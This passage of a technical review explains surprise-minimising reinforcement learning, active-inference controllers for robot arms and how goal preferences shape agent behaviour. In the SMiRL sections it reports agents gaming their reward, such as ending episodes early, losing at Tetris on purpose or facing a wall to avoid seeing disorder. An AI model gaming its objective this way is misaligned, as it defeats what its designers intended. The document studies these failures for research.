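Berseth and colleagues used a board four cells wide and ten high, with pieces made of three squares. They compared SMiRL with an agent trained on the true reward, which was −1 for each death and 0 otherwise, and with two novelty-seeking agents, ICM and RND. After 3,000 epochs of training, SMiRL played without dying, matching the agent trained on the true reward. It learned to clear rows, which keeps the board in low, familiar states. The novelty-seekers built increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their scores fell. SMiRL probably succeeded partly because it gets a reward at every step, while the true reward stays at 0 until the agent dies.

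In both Doom tasks, *TakeCover* and *DefendTheLine*, enemies throw fireballs at the player. The researchers fitted Gaussian distributions to a heavily reduced version of the screen image. An exploding fireball changes the image abruptly, and SMiRL learned to dodge the fireballs. In another task, a simulated two-legged body started at the edge of a cliff in a random pose, moving forward at one metre per second. With SMiRL, it learned to brace itself against the ground and stop at the edge, whereas the novelty-seeking agents learned to jump off.

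These results depended on changes to the games. In Doom, SMiRL at first learned to end the episode as soon as possible, because a restart returned it to a familiar starting state. The researchers had to turn on "god mode", which keeps the player alive, during training. In Tetris, the agent could keep entropy low by quickly stacking its pieces in a single tower and losing, so the researchers added "soft resets", which clear the board when the stack reaches the top but continue the episode and its record. The jump from a full board to an empty one then counts against the agent. SMiRL received no reward for surviving, but the researchers wanted it to survive, so they stopped it from ending episodes early, as its own reward favoured. The cliff result depends less on such changes, since the body also fell less often when they trained it with episodes of fixed length.

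The haunted house tested whether the agent would accept more surprise early on in exchange for less later. Enemies chase the agent through a building with a safe room at the far side, and the doors on the way change position between episodes. Searching for the doors is more surprising at first than staying put, but the safe room is calm. SMiRL alone did not explore enough to find the room. It succeeded when the researchers added a bonus for visiting places it had rarely been, and the agent then had higher surprise early in the episode and much lower surprise later.

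The curiosity bonus and the SMiRL reward measure novelty over different periods, so they do not simply cancel. The bonus compares a place with everything the agent has experienced in training, while SMiRL compares a state with the current episode only. SMiRL lacks the information-gain term of expected free energy, so its designers had to add the bonus separately.

### Stable and unstable environments

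Tetris suits SMiRL because pieces keep falling whatever the agent does. If no pieces fell, the agent could reach the maximum reward, zero, by leaving the board alone, which is the dark room problem again. *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) points out that an agent in an undisturbed environment achieves minimum entropy by not acting.

Berseth and colleagues call an environment unstable if disruptive events make its states more varied even when the agent does nothing purposeful. To measure this, they estimated the entropy of the states visited by SMiRL, by the novelty-seeking agent RND and by an agent acting at random. They subtracted the random agent's entropy from each of the other two and added the results. A negative sum indicates an unstable environment.

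| Game | SMiRL minus random | RND minus random | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DefendTheLine* | −43.1 | −0.3 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | −11.9 | 1.5 | −10.4 |
| *Space Invaders* | −10.2 | 1.9 | −8.3 |
| *Gravitar* | −26.5 | 30.8 | 4.3 |
| *Berzerk* | −2.9 | 17.2 | 14.3 |

Random play in Tetris is almost as disorderly as deliberate novelty-seeking, so SMiRL has a lot of disorder to remove. In the Atari game *Berzerk*, random play is almost as orderly as SMiRL's, so the agent learns little by minimising surprise. Berseth and colleagues therefore expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games.

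The sum is a rough guide. SMiRL lowered entropy more in *Gravitar* than in Tetris, yet *Gravitar* counts as stable because RND raised entropy by even more. A designer also has to train both agents before computing the sum, so it is of limited use for deciding in advance whether SMiRL suits a task. Low entropy also need not mean good play, because the measure doesn't take the game's goal into account.

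Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, showed the contrast in two small worlds. A surprise-minimising agent placed among randomly moving butterflies catches them, because each one it removes makes the scene less varied. In a maze where nothing else moves, the same kind of agent stands still.

### What counts as a state

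Berseth and colleagues write that SMiRL's behaviour is "strongly influenced by the choice of state representation". On the three-cell board, for example, if the state omits the top cell, a full column and a column with only its bottom cell full both earn −0.92. The agent then has no immediate reason to keep the column low, although the game and the reward formula haven't changed.

The form of the density also matters, because a density that treats the cells as independent does not reflect whether a combination of cell values is new. Suppose a board of two cells alternates between both full and both empty. Each cell is full half the time, so each probability is 0.5. A board with just one full cell has never occurred, but its reward is 2 ln 0.5 = −1.39, the same as for the two familiar boards.

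When the agent sees only part of its surroundings, it can lower surprise by looking away. In *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021) put SMiRL in a building where some rooms were empty and others had lights that changed colour at random. The agent, which saw only a window of five by five squares, turned to face the wall or stayed in the empty rooms. The lights were still changing, but they no longer affected the observations used to compute its reward. A household robot similarly rewarded for seeing a tidy room might point its camera at the ceiling instead of tidying, if that were easier.

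Two results from the Atari game *Freeway*, where the player has to cross a busy road, are hard to reconcile. Fickinger and colleagues found that SMiRL did well, and explained that low entropy meant not being hit by cars. Hugessen and colleagues trained a surprise-minimising agent on images from the same game, and it scored zero. The two teams used different learning algorithms, so the representation may not explain the difference. Still, "minimise surprise" was evidently too loose a specification to determine whether the agent would cross the road.

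Berseth and colleagues suggest using this sensitivity to design tasks, by choosing what the agent observes instead of writing a reward. They also tried a more direct method, filling the agent's record with copies of a desired board before an episode of Tetris. The agent then arranged its pieces to imitate that board, whether it was a checkerboard or a box. The algorithm was unchanged, but the starting record served as a preference distribution. Unlike fixed preferences, the copies lose influence as new states accumulate, so their effect depends on how many the designer includes.

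### Surprise as a second reward

A designer can also add the SMiRL reward to an ordinary task reward. The agent then maximises the task reward plus α times the SMiRL reward, where α is a weight the designer chooses. Berseth and colleagues found that this sped up learning in *DefendTheLine* and in a walking task, and reduced deaths and falls. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) applied the combined reward to energy pricing, where a weight of about 0.12 worked best and energy use became steadier.

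Berseth and colleagues suggested that such a term might soften the effects of a badly written reward, since it discourages unusual behaviour that the designer probably did not intend. This assumes that unusual behaviour is usually bad. Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025), in *Of Mice and Machines*, found a problem with that assumption when they compared mice with simulated prey in an arena patrolled by a robot predator. The mice often waited near the entrance, but the standard reinforcement-learning agent never did, and adding a SMiRL-style penalty did not change this. Han and colleagues attribute this to the penalty discouraging all surprising transitions alike, including a move from danger to safety.

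Their experiment is weaker evidence against SMiRL itself. They replaced the density with the prediction error of a learned world model, which measures how badly the agent forecast a state rather than how rare the state was. Their printed formula would also reward unlikely states, although the text describes a penalty, so the sign is probably a misprint. A different penalty, for situations where the estimated value of the available actions varied widely, did produce waiting when combined with extra weight on memories of being caught. This agent waited in about 32 per cent of runs, compared with 28 per cent for the mice.

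### Agents that both seek and avoid surprise

Berseth and colleagues presented SMiRL at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2021. Most later work tried to preserve how SMiRL agents behave in unstable worlds while avoiding their inactivity in stable ones.

Fickinger and colleagues gave one body two policies that take turns. The Control policy minimises surprise, and the Explore policy earns reward for the surprise that Control then experiences. Explore gains little from a room of flashing lights if Control can walk out, so it has to look for situations where surprise is harder to reduce. In the building with the lights, Control first learned to go to a dark room. Explore learned to take the body back to the lights, and Control responded by learning to lock the door. During training, the pair visited every room.

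Zhao and colleagues dropped the contest and trained one network with two sets of skills. In training, it seeks surprise in the first half of every episode and avoids it in the second. They chose this fixed schedule because a designer often cannot tell how disorderly an environment will be. A robot butler, for example, does routine chores but may one day have to put out a fire.

Hugessen and colleagues let the agent choose at the start of each episode whether to seek or avoid surprise. It chooses using a bandit algorithm, which learns from experience which of several options gives the highest reward. The algorithm's reward is the percentage by which the episode's final entropy differs, in either direction, from that of random play. A large difference is taken to show that the agent has control. The agent learned to seek surprise in the maze and avoid it in Tetris, and it did well in both.

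With butterflies, however, the agent's choice depended on how crowded the map was. The agent caught them on a large, sparse map, where random play catches few and catching them therefore makes the bigger difference. It avoided them on a crowded map, where random play catches many by accident and avoiding them makes the bigger difference. The feedback correctly reflected what the agent could control, but the designers wanted butterflies caught on both maps.

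*PRIME*, an agent from July 2026, uses a single reward both to explore and to seek predictability. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) defines this reward as the information-gain term of expected free energy minus a penalty for unpredictable transitions. While the agent is still learning how a region works, information gain dominates and it explores. Once there is nothing left to learn, only the penalty remains, and the agent prefers predictable actions. The program estimates information gain by counting how often it has tried an action in a situation.

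PRIME caught 3.47 butterflies per episode, compared with 2.71 for SMiRL and 2.29 for random play. In its best stretch of training, PRIME reached the maze exit in 79 per cent of episodes, compared with 1 per cent for SMiRL. RND, an older novelty-seeking method, caught 3.26 butterflies and reached the exit in every episode of its best stretch, so results from two such simple worlds do not establish that the new reward is needed. By the end of training, PRIME reached the exit in only 4 per cent of episodes. Furutanpey and Dustdar expected this decline, since an agent without preferences has no reason to return to an exit it already knows.

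In *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (October 2026), Shah, Chung and colleagues objected that rewards of this general kind still depend on the designer's expertise, because someone has to choose the variables whose information the agent measures. They instead reward the rate at which small disturbances would grow if the agent stopped correcting them. This favours positions that are precarious but controllable, such as standing upright. With no other reward, their agents swung chains of up to three pendulums from hanging to almost fully upright and held them there. To make simulated legged bodies hop and run, they still had to add a reward for forward speed. The speed reward alone had produced bodies that bounced and scooted along the ground.

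## A robot arm that confuses its goal with its position

The surprise-minimising agents had no target and settled into whatever states became familiar. An industrial robot arm has to reach joint angles that someone sets, often while carrying a load of unknown weight. *A Novel Adaptive Controller for Robot Manipulators Based on Active Inference* (2019), by Pezzato, Ferrari and Hernández Corbato, presents a controller that does this by minimising free energy. As in the living-room thermostat, the goal is an expectation in the agent's model. The controller worked on a real arm without an accurate model of it. However, it misjudged the arm's position whenever the arm was away from its goal. Pezzato and other researchers later worked out why.

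### The controller in three equations

Each joint has one sensor for its angle and one for its velocity. Let o and o′ stand for their readings, μ, μ′ and μ″ for the controller's beliefs about the angle, velocity and acceleration, and η for the goal angle. The precisions Π₁ to Π₄ weight the errors. For a single joint, the free energy is, apart from a constant,

F = ½ Π₁ (o − μ)² + ½ Π₂ (o′ − μ′)² + ½ Π₃ (μ′ − (η − μ))² + ½ Π₄ (μ″ + μ′)²

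The first two terms are sensory prediction errors, and the third contains the goal. According to the model, a joint moves towards η at a speed equal to the distance left, so a joint that is 0.5 radians short should be moving at 0.5 radians per second and slowing down. The fourth term extends this expectation to the acceleration. As with the agent on a line with a heat source, the model is deliberately false, because the arm does not drift towards its goal by itself.

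The controller updates its belief about the angle by moving down the slope of F:

dμ/dt = μ′ + κ [ Π₁ (o − μ) − Π₃ (μ′ + μ − η) ]

Here κ is a learning rate. The first term moves the belief at the believed velocity, the Π₁ term pulls it towards the reading, and the Π₃ term pulls it towards the goal. Similar equations update μ′ and μ″.

The torque u does not appear in F, so the controller can lower F only through the effect of the torque on the readings:

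du/dt = −κₐ [ Π₁ (o − μ) + Π₂ (o′ − μ′) ]

If the reading is below the belief, the torque rises at a rate set by a second learning rate, κₐ. An exact version would also include how much each reading changes with the torque, which depends on the arm's pose and mass. Pezzato and colleagues replaced this quantity with 1, so the control law assumes only one thing about the arm's dynamics, that a positive torque turns a joint in the positive direction.

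### Adapting without a model of the arm

To test how well such a controller adapts, Pezzato and colleagues tuned it in a deliberately poor simulation, in which the arm's links were plain cuboids and their masses had random errors of 20 per cent. In the same simulation, they tuned a model reference adaptive controller, an established type that keeps adjusting its gains so that each joint follows a chosen response. They then transferred both controllers, without retuning, to a real Franka Emika Panda, an arm with seven joints. Unlike the simulated arm, the real one compensated for gravity by itself and carried an extra attachment at its tip.

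The established controller triggered an immediate safety stop. The active inference controller moved the arm to its targets, with some jitter that was worst in the sixth joint. The researchers then retuned both controllers on the real arm and had them lift a nearly empty water bottle (0.1 kg) and a full one (0.7 kg). Both adapted to the heavier bottle, but the active inference controller oscillated less and gave way more easily when a person pushed the arm. The active inference controller had six parameters to tune, compared with 17 per joint for the established controller, and ran fast enough for the Panda's 1,000 control cycles per second. Pezzato and colleagues left a proof of its stability as an open question.

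The six parameters still had to be set carefully. In *Active Inference for Integrated State-Estimation, Control, and Learning* (2020), Baioumy, Duckworth and colleagues raised Π₃ from 0.1 to 0.3 on a pick-and-place task. The arm oscillated without settling, and its average error rose from 0.028 to 0.088 radians. When they let the controller adjust its sensor precisions and a time constant as it ran, the average error was 0.025 radians.

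Much of the controller's adaptability is familiar from PID control, the standard way to regulate motors and thermostats. A PID controller computes the error e = η − o and adds three terms: one proportional to the error, one to its integral over time and one to its derivative. The integral term grows as long as any error remains, so it eventually compensates for a heavy bottle without information about the bottle's weight.

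Baioumy and colleagues made the relation exact by introducing the time constant τ, so that the model expects a joint to approach its goal at speed (η − μ)/τ. As τ shrinks towards zero, the goal pulls so hard that μ equals η, and the control law becomes

du/dt = κₐ Π₁ e + κₐ Π₂ de/dt

Integrating both sides gives a PI controller, which is PID without the derivative term. The precision of the angle sensor sets the integral gain, and the precision of the velocity sensor sets the proportional gain. An acceleration sensor would add the derivative term. As τ grows without limit, the goal's influence disappears and the controller becomes a filter, which estimates the joint's angle but does not change it. The 2019 controller, with τ = 1, lies between these two cases. *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) had already derived PID control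 from active inference, so the review *Predictive Coding* (2021) treats it as a special case.

The controller's success on the Panda arm may therefore come more from integral action than from inference. Pezzato and colleagues compared their controller only with the adaptive one, so their experiment does not show how well a well-tuned PID controller would have performed.

### A belief halfway to the goal

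*Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control* (Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues, 2022) traces the controller's faults to two design choices. The controller encodes the goal as a prior on the arm's current state, and its model does not include the controller's actions.

The effect of the first choice follows from the free energy. The belief settles where the slope of F with respect to μ is zero, which means that the pull of the reading balances the pull of the goal:

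Π₁ (o − μ) = Π₃ (μ′ + μ − η)

Solving for μ gives

μ = [ Π₁ o + Π₃ (η − μ′) ] / (Π₁ + Π₃)

The belief is a weighted average of the reading and the goal, with a correction for the believed velocity. In one simulation, an obstacle blocked the arm while the first joint read −0.355 radians. The goal was −0.2, the two variances were equal and the believed velocity was 0.053 radians per second, so

μ = (−0.355 − 0.2 − 0.053) / 2 = −0.304

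The believed joint angle was off by 0.051 radians, or about three degrees. The believed velocity was also wrong, because the arm was stuck but the same prior implied that a joint short of its goal should be moving towards it. The living-room thermostat's estimate had the same bias.

No choice of precisions removes the bias without also losing control of the arm. If Π₃ is zero, the belief follows the reading, but then the prediction errors vanish and the torque stops changing. The arm moves because its belief about its position is wrong, and that belief becomes accurate only once the arm reaches the goal.

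A belief biased towards the goal is harmless if nothing else uses it. A thermostat set to 21 degrees can work with a poor estimate of the temperature until the room gets there. But a robot also needs its joint angles for other purposes, such as detecting collisions. The bias may also make the error figures from 2020 too low, because the printed formula measures the distance from the goal to the belief rather than to the arm.

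### Noise, alarms and a growing command

When a controller learns a sensor's precision by lowering F, the learned variance settles at the average of (o − μ)², which equals the sensor's noise variance only if μ is right. With the belief off by 0.051 radians, a perfect encoder would appear to have a standard deviation of 0.051 radians. Baioumy and colleagues had noticed in 2020 that the learned values were far above the real noise. The values still worked as controller gains, which is why learning them reduced the oscillations.

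The bias also causes false alarms about broken sensors. In fault-tolerant control, a robot has to detect a failed sensor and carry on without it. A 2020 version of the arm controller did this by checking prediction errors. If a reading differed too much from the belief, the controller declared the sensor faulty and set its precision to zero. *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference* (Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues, 2021) points out that the same error jumps whenever someone sets a new goal, because the belief moves towards the goal before the arm does. A collision has a similar effect. The 2020 version avoided false alarms only because its threshold was very loose. A threshold tight enough to catch small faults would have flagged healthy sensors as faulty during ordinary pick-and-place work.

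The third consequence is that the torque command keeps rising while the obstacle blocks the arm. At −0.355, the angle error is −0.051 and the velocity error is −0.053, so if both precisions are 1, the command rises by 0.104κₐ every second. Control engineers call this integrator windup. When the obstacle goes away, the accumulated torque drives the arm past its goal. Ordinary PID controllers have the same weakness, so windup comes from the control law's integral form and would remain even if τ were so small that the belief equalled the goal.

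### Moving the goal to the action

The repaired controller, which Baioumy and colleagues first published in April 2021 and analysed more fully in July 2022, has a model that includes the action u. For one joint, its free energy is, again apart from a constant,

F = ½ Π₁ (o − μ)² + ½ Πₓ (μ − x̂)² + ½ Πᵤ (u − f(μ, η))²

The second term compares the belief with x̂, a forecast of the current angle. The controller computes x̂ by adding the believed velocity times the time step to its previous estimate. The goal now appears only in the third term, where f is a control rule that the designer chooses, such as a PID controller, to compute the command from the believed angle and the goal.

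Lowering F with respect to u drives the command to f(μ, η). At that point the third term is zero and exerts no pull on the belief, which settles at

μ = ( Π₁ o + Πₓ x̂ ) / (Π₁ + Πₓ)

This has the same form as the biased formula, but with a forecast in place of the goal. For the blocked joint, the reading, forecast and belief are all about −0.355. Baioumy and colleagues present this as a proof of convergence that the original controller lacked. It gives the point where the belief and command settle, but whether a real arm gets there still depends on the designer's choice of f.

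To compare the two controllers, each performed 100 random reaching tasks with a simulated two-joint arm. In the blocked version, an obstacle stopped the arm at a random moment in the first three seconds and held it for one to three seconds.

| Average over 100 tasks | Original, unblocked | Repaired, unblocked | Original, blocked | Repaired, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | 0.12% | 8.44% | 43.90% | 11.65% |
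| Error of the belief (radians) | 0.042 | 0.0004 | 0.1695 | 0.0005 |
| Final distance from the goal (radians) | 0.00003 | 0.0058 | 0.00006 | 0.0053 |
| Settling time (seconds) | 3.70 | 5.15 | 5.04 | 5.86 |

The repair made the belief more than 300 times as accurate in the blocked tasks and cut the overshoot to about a quarter. But the repaired controller stopped about 0.005 radians (0.3 degrees) from its goal, where the original was almost exact, and it took longer to settle. In unblocked tasks, it overshot by 8.44 per cent, while the original barely overshot. Baioumy and colleagues attribute the original's small final error to its strong integral action, so a designer could probably reduce the repaired controller's error by strengthening the integral term in f.

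The unbiased belief explains only part of the lower overshoot after a collision. Making f a separate PID rule also lets the designer limit its integral term alone, which is an ordinary remedy for windup. The accuracy of the belief is the clearer result because it follows directly from where the goal is placed in the model.

In the first test, a person pushed, pulled and held a real Panda arm that was set to keep its position. The original controller overshot widely after the person let go. Baioumy and colleagues intended the arm for shops and consider this overshoot a danger to people and to goods such as fruit. The repaired controller returned more smoothly, though it was slower to remove the last of the error. In a second test, the arm had to follow a target that swung back and forth. The original controller never caught up, partly because its model accepts a goal position but no goal velocity.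 More aggressive tuning would have helped it keep up but worsened the overshoot after collisions. For both tests on the real arm, the paper shows traces of a single joint instead of averages over many runs, so the evidence for the size of the improvement comes mainly from the simulation.

### Sensors that fail

When the goal is kept out of the arm's belief about its position, a large prediction error is a better sign of a broken sensor. In the 2021 simulations, Baioumy and colleagues derived the error threshold from the highest probability of a false alarm that the designer would accept. To identify the failed sensor, the controller computed two extra estimates, one from the joint sensors alone and one from a camera alone.

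Eight seconds into a run, the researchers froze the encoder of the first joint. The controller detected this and set the encoder's precision to zero within 60 milliseconds. The arm then reached its target using the remaining sensors, with a final error of 0.003 radians. Without this recovery, the controller's belief remained a compromise between the frozen encoder and the working camera, and the joint ended 0.167 radians from its target.

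A controller can also lower the precision gradually. The one in *Towards Stochastic Fault-tolerant Control using Precision Learning and Active Inference* (Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues, 2021) learns the precision of every sensor continuously, with no alarm threshold. The frozen encoder's precision fell as its readings diverged from the belief. For the affected joint, the mean squared error of the belief was 0.000054, compared with 0.0036 without fault tolerance. Switching the encoder off gave an error about nine times lower, 0.000006, but required data collected in advance to set the threshold. Gradual learning, however, gave the operator no warning of the fault. *Beta Residuals* (Baioumy, Hartemink and colleagues, 2022) addressed this by converting the learned statistics into a probability that a given sensor has failed.

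### Active inference or estimation plus control

Baioumy and colleagues attribute the bias to one controller rather than to active inference in general. Their repaired version still computes its belief and its command by lowering a single free energy, and they argue that other designs can do the same while remaining consistent with the framework. Including the action in the model also makes the controller easier to extend. A prior centred on zero torque penalises effort, one centred on the previous torque smooths jerky motion, and another can add a precomputed command.

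But they also write that the repaired controller's belief depends only on forecasts and observations, "exactly as in a Kalman filter", the standard method for estimating a changing state from noisy data. The controller's command converges to the output of f, which can be a PID controller. An engineer could therefore build nearly the same system without knowing about free energy, by connecting a filter to a PID controller.

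In *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) reject this separation. As in their account of the dark room, they regard inaccurate perception as a prerequisite for acting. They simulated a block on a frictionless surface that had to stop at a given point, and gave it a model in which an imaginary spring pulled it there and an imaginary damper slowed it down. The block's estimates of its position and speed were very inaccurate, but it stopped in the right place. When they added an outside force that the model did not include, the block held its position, while a conventional design with separate estimation and control drifted.

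That experiment is better evidence for integral control than for biased perception. Baltieri and Buckley themselves attribute the block's robustness to integral control, which their conventional design lacked and which an engineer can add to a separate controller. The repaired arm also shows that a machine can act on an accurate belief, as long as another part of it compares that belief with the goal.

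Whether the repaired controller counts as active inference depends on which part of the theory is essential. If an agent has to act by making its sensations match its expectations, the controller doesn't count, because the error that drives it is between a command and a rule for choosing commands. If lowering a single free energy is enough, it counts, but so would almost any controller, since a designer can always write a controller's output as the centre of a Gaussian distribution. Critics call the free energy principle trivial, and this second definition is open to the same objection. For someone building a robot, keeping the goal separate from the estimated position matters more than what the controller is called.

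Some researchers also still defend the original controller's other design choice, leaving actions out of the model. In two simulated navigation tasks, *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) found that agents that had to infer their own past actions from observations performed comparably to agents that knew them. However, these were discrete agents with a separate preference distribution, so their goals did not bias their beliefs about where they were.

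### Goals for the future

A goal can remain an expectation without distorting the estimate of the arm's current position if the model places the goal in the future. *Beta Residuals* describes such a controller alongside the repaired one. Its prior is that the arm will be at the goal at the next time step, and it infers the action that would make this true. Expecting the blocked joint to be at −0.2 at the next step is compatible with estimating that it is at −0.355 now, whereas the 2019 model had to average the two values. This controller needs a transition model, which predicts what each action will do, and the 2019 controller had won praise for working without one.

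Later work has used both the original and the repaired controller. The survey *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (2021) describes the original's transfer to a real robot without retuning as a great advantage, but notes that learning its parameters exposed limits of the standard formulation. *Active Inference for an Intelligent Agent in Autonomous Reconnaissance Missions* (2025) cites work on adaptive and fault-tolerant arms to support using free energy in its own control loop. *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (2025) uses linked prediction errors to coordinate the base and arm of a robot doing long household tasks.

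In October 2026, Paterson, Stein and colleagues, in *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm*, expressed the goal entirely as preferences over future outcomes. Their simulated arm, with three to six links, has to touch two of four objects at once. A separate program infers which two the user wants from yes-or-no reactions to proposed movements. The arm's controller estimates the joint angles from its sensors and a model of the arm's motion, without reference to the objects. It then generates 32 or 64 random sequences of torques, predicts where each would take the arm, scores the predictions against the preferences and applies the first torque of the best sequence before planning again. Paterson and colleagues switched off the controller's information-gain term, so it chose movements by preference alone. If an obstacle blocked this arm, the goal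 would not bias the controller's estimate of the arm's position. Its plans would still depend on how accurately it predicts the arm's movement.

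## Goals written as probabilities in small simulated worlds

Writing a goal as preferences over future outcomes, as Paterson and colleagues did for their simulated arm, keeps the goal from distorting the robot's estimate of its own position. The designer still has to choose the probabilities, and a poor choice can produce odd behaviour even when the agent's model of the world is perfect.

Suppose an agent has to find food, and its preference distribution gives food a probability of 0.9 and no food a probability of 0.1. The agent can always tell whether it has found food, and it has nothing left to learn about how its world works. Ambiguity and information gain about the parameters are then both zero, so the expected free energy of a plan is just its risk. One plan is certain to lead to food, and another has an 80 per cent chance. Their risks are

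certain food: ln (1 / 0.9) = 0.105 nats

80 per cent chance: 0.8 ln (0.8 / 0.9) + 0.2 ln (0.2 / 0.1) = 0.044 nats

The agent takes the gamble because it has the lower risk, and so goes hungry one time in five. An agent that used the logarithms of the same preferences as rewards would take the certain food, which has an expected reward of −0.105, compared with −0.545 for the gamble. If the designer changes the preferences to 0.99 and 0.01, the active-inference agent also takes the certain food, because the risk is now 0.010 for the food and 0.429 for the gamble.

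### Matching a distribution

The odd choice follows from the definition of risk, which splits into two parts:

risk = −(expected log-preference) − (entropy of the predicted outcomes)

A reward maximiser uses only the first part. The second works as a bonus for plans whose outcome is uncertain.

| Preference for food | Plan | Expected log-preference | Entropy bonus | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Certain food | −0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |
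| 0.9 | 80% chance | −0.545 | 0.500 | 0.044 |
| 0.99 | Certain food | −0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.99 | 80% chance | −0.929 | 0.500 | 0.429 |

The bonus for the gamble is 0.500 nats whatever the preferences are, while the penalty for going hungry grows as the designer assigns hunger a lower probability. The agent switches to the certain food when its preference for food exceeds about 0.924. Stronger preferences reduce the problem but don't remove it. At 0.99, the agent would still choose a plan with a 98 per cent chance of food over certain food, because that plan has a risk of only 0.004.

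These comparisons assume that the agent always follows the plan with the lowest risk. If it instead samples a plan from the softmax probabilities, it takes the 80 per cent gamble about 52 per cent of the time with the first preferences and still about 40 per cent of the time with the second.

*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) sorts the objectives of such agents into two classes. With an evidence objective, the agent maximises the expected log-preference. With a divergence objective, it tries to match the distribution of predicted outcomes to the preferred one. In a numerical test using a preference distribution with two humps, the evidence objective concentrated nearly all the predicted outcomes at the highest point, while the divergence objective reproduced both humps almost exactly. The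 two objectives coincide only when the preferences have a single very sharp peak.

Millidge and colleagues see an advantage in this. People in choice experiments often show probability matching. If one option gives a reward 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, they pick the worse option about one time in ten instead of never. Minimising a divergence produces the same pattern, and the extra exploration may help when the odds change. But the agent matches its preferences, not the rewards, so it reproduces the human pattern only if someone has set the preferences to the right values.

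The entropy bonus also produces the agent's curiosity about hidden states. When observations are unambiguous, the entropy of the outcomes equals the information the agent expects to gain by seeing them. The agent learns nothing new from the certain plan, but by gambling it finds out whether it has food. It receives a bonus of 0.500 nats for resolving uncertainty that its own choice created.

Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, compares this kind of information with the value of information in economics, which is the extra reward a decision-maker can expect from acting on what it learns. In the food example that value is zero, because no decision follows the discovery. In longer tasks the information term often helps, because the usual active-inference planner scores fixed sequences of actions as if it would never revise its beliefs,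 and so undervalues plans that begin by gathering information. Wei shows that the term partly corrects this and brings the agent closer to the best possible reward-seeker, but warns that it can also lead the agent away from collecting reward.

*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) shows that a designer can cancel the bonus by setting the target to the exponential of the reward multiplied by the probabilities that the agent itself predicts. These probabilities then appear on both sides of the divergence and drop out, so the agent maximises plain expected reward. But the target now changes with every plan, so it no longer describes a fixed set of outcomes that the designer wants.

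### When the agent does maximise reward

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, worked out when an agent with fixed preferences behaves like a reward maximiser. They convert rewards into preferences with

C(s) ∝ exp( β R(s) )

where R(s) is the reward for being in state s and β sets how strongly the agent prefers rewarding states. If food is worth 1 and no food is worth 0, a β of 2.20 gives food a preference of 0.9, and a β of 4.60 gives it 0.99. As β grows, differences in reward count for more and more, while the entropy bonus stays the same size. In the limit, the plan with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. Entropy and ambiguity only break ties, in favour of plans that keep more future states open and lead to more informative observations.

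The proof assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities and infers its state exactly. A program can only use a large β, not the limit itself, because a preference of zero would give infinite risk to every plan with any chance of failure.

Even then, the standard planner is guaranteed to choose the best action only when it plans one step ahead. Suppose door A leads at random to one of two rooms. The food is on the left in one room and on the right in the other, and the agent can see which room it has entered. Door B leads to food 70 per cent of the time, whatever the agent does next. An agent that goes through door A and then chooses left or right based on the room it sees will always find food. But the standard planner scores fixed sequences, and "A, left" and "A, right" each succeed only half the time, so it chooses door B.

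The remedy is sophisticated inference, a version of active inference that plans backwards from the last step. It scores each action assuming that the agent will choose well in whatever state it reaches. Da Costa and colleagues prove that this version maximises reward over any finite number of steps, under the same assumptions. A designer who wants a reward maximiser therefore needs both sharp preferences and a suitable planner, such as this one.

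### Four ways to write one destination

In December 2025, Torresan and colleagues tested how the form of the preferences affects agents that still have to learn how their world works. Each agent started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom right corner. It could see which tile it was on, but it did not know at first what its four actions did. It also had to infer which actions it had already taken. Each episode lasted five time steps, which allowed four moves. Of the 256 possible plans, only the six that combine two moves down with two moves right reach the corner.

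The researchers varied the preferences in two ways. A hard goal put almost all the probability on one tile, while a soft goal spread it over the tiles according to their distance from the target. Some agents also had intermediate goals, with a different preference distribution at each step, and these distributions together traced a route to the corner. The others had the same distribution, centred on the corner, at every step. The researchers trained ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes.

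| | With intermediate goals | Destination only |
|---|---|---|
| Hard goal | Every agent succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards | Slower learning, with a sharp drop near episode 50 |
| Soft goal | Slower learning, with some failures even after episode 17 | Slower learning, with a deeper drop near episode 50 |

Without intermediate goals, the agents recovered quickly from the drop, and at least 60 per cent of them reached the corner in most of the remaining episodes. Torresan and colleagues report that the agents reached the goal 15 per cent of the time with soft goals and 14.2 per cent with hard ones. These figures appear to be shares of time steps rather than episodes, which would explain why they are far below the success rates. The corner is four moves from the start, so an agent can be there only at the last of the five steps, and a perfect agent would score 20 per cent. If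 so, the agents succeeded in about 75 per cent of episodes with soft goals and 71 per cent with hard ones. This difference is weak evidence that soft goals are better, because it comes from ten agents of each kind on one small grid.

Agents with hard intermediate goals found one route and kept to it, so they learned little about what their actions did elsewhere in the grid. Agents without intermediate goals made more mistakes, but they discovered all six routes and learned more of the transition table. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if a route were blocked, though they did not test this. Intermediate goals also require a designer who already knows a good route, which is often what the agent is supposed to find.

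### Why untried plans looked good

The drop near episode 50 is more surprising than slow learning would be, because the agents had already found the corner before they began to miss it. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* reports a similar drop in an earlier experiment on the same grid. Every agent succeeded by about episode 38, but the success rate then fell below 50 per cent in some episodes. The drop also occurred in agents that knew their own past actions, so having to infer those actions did not cause it.

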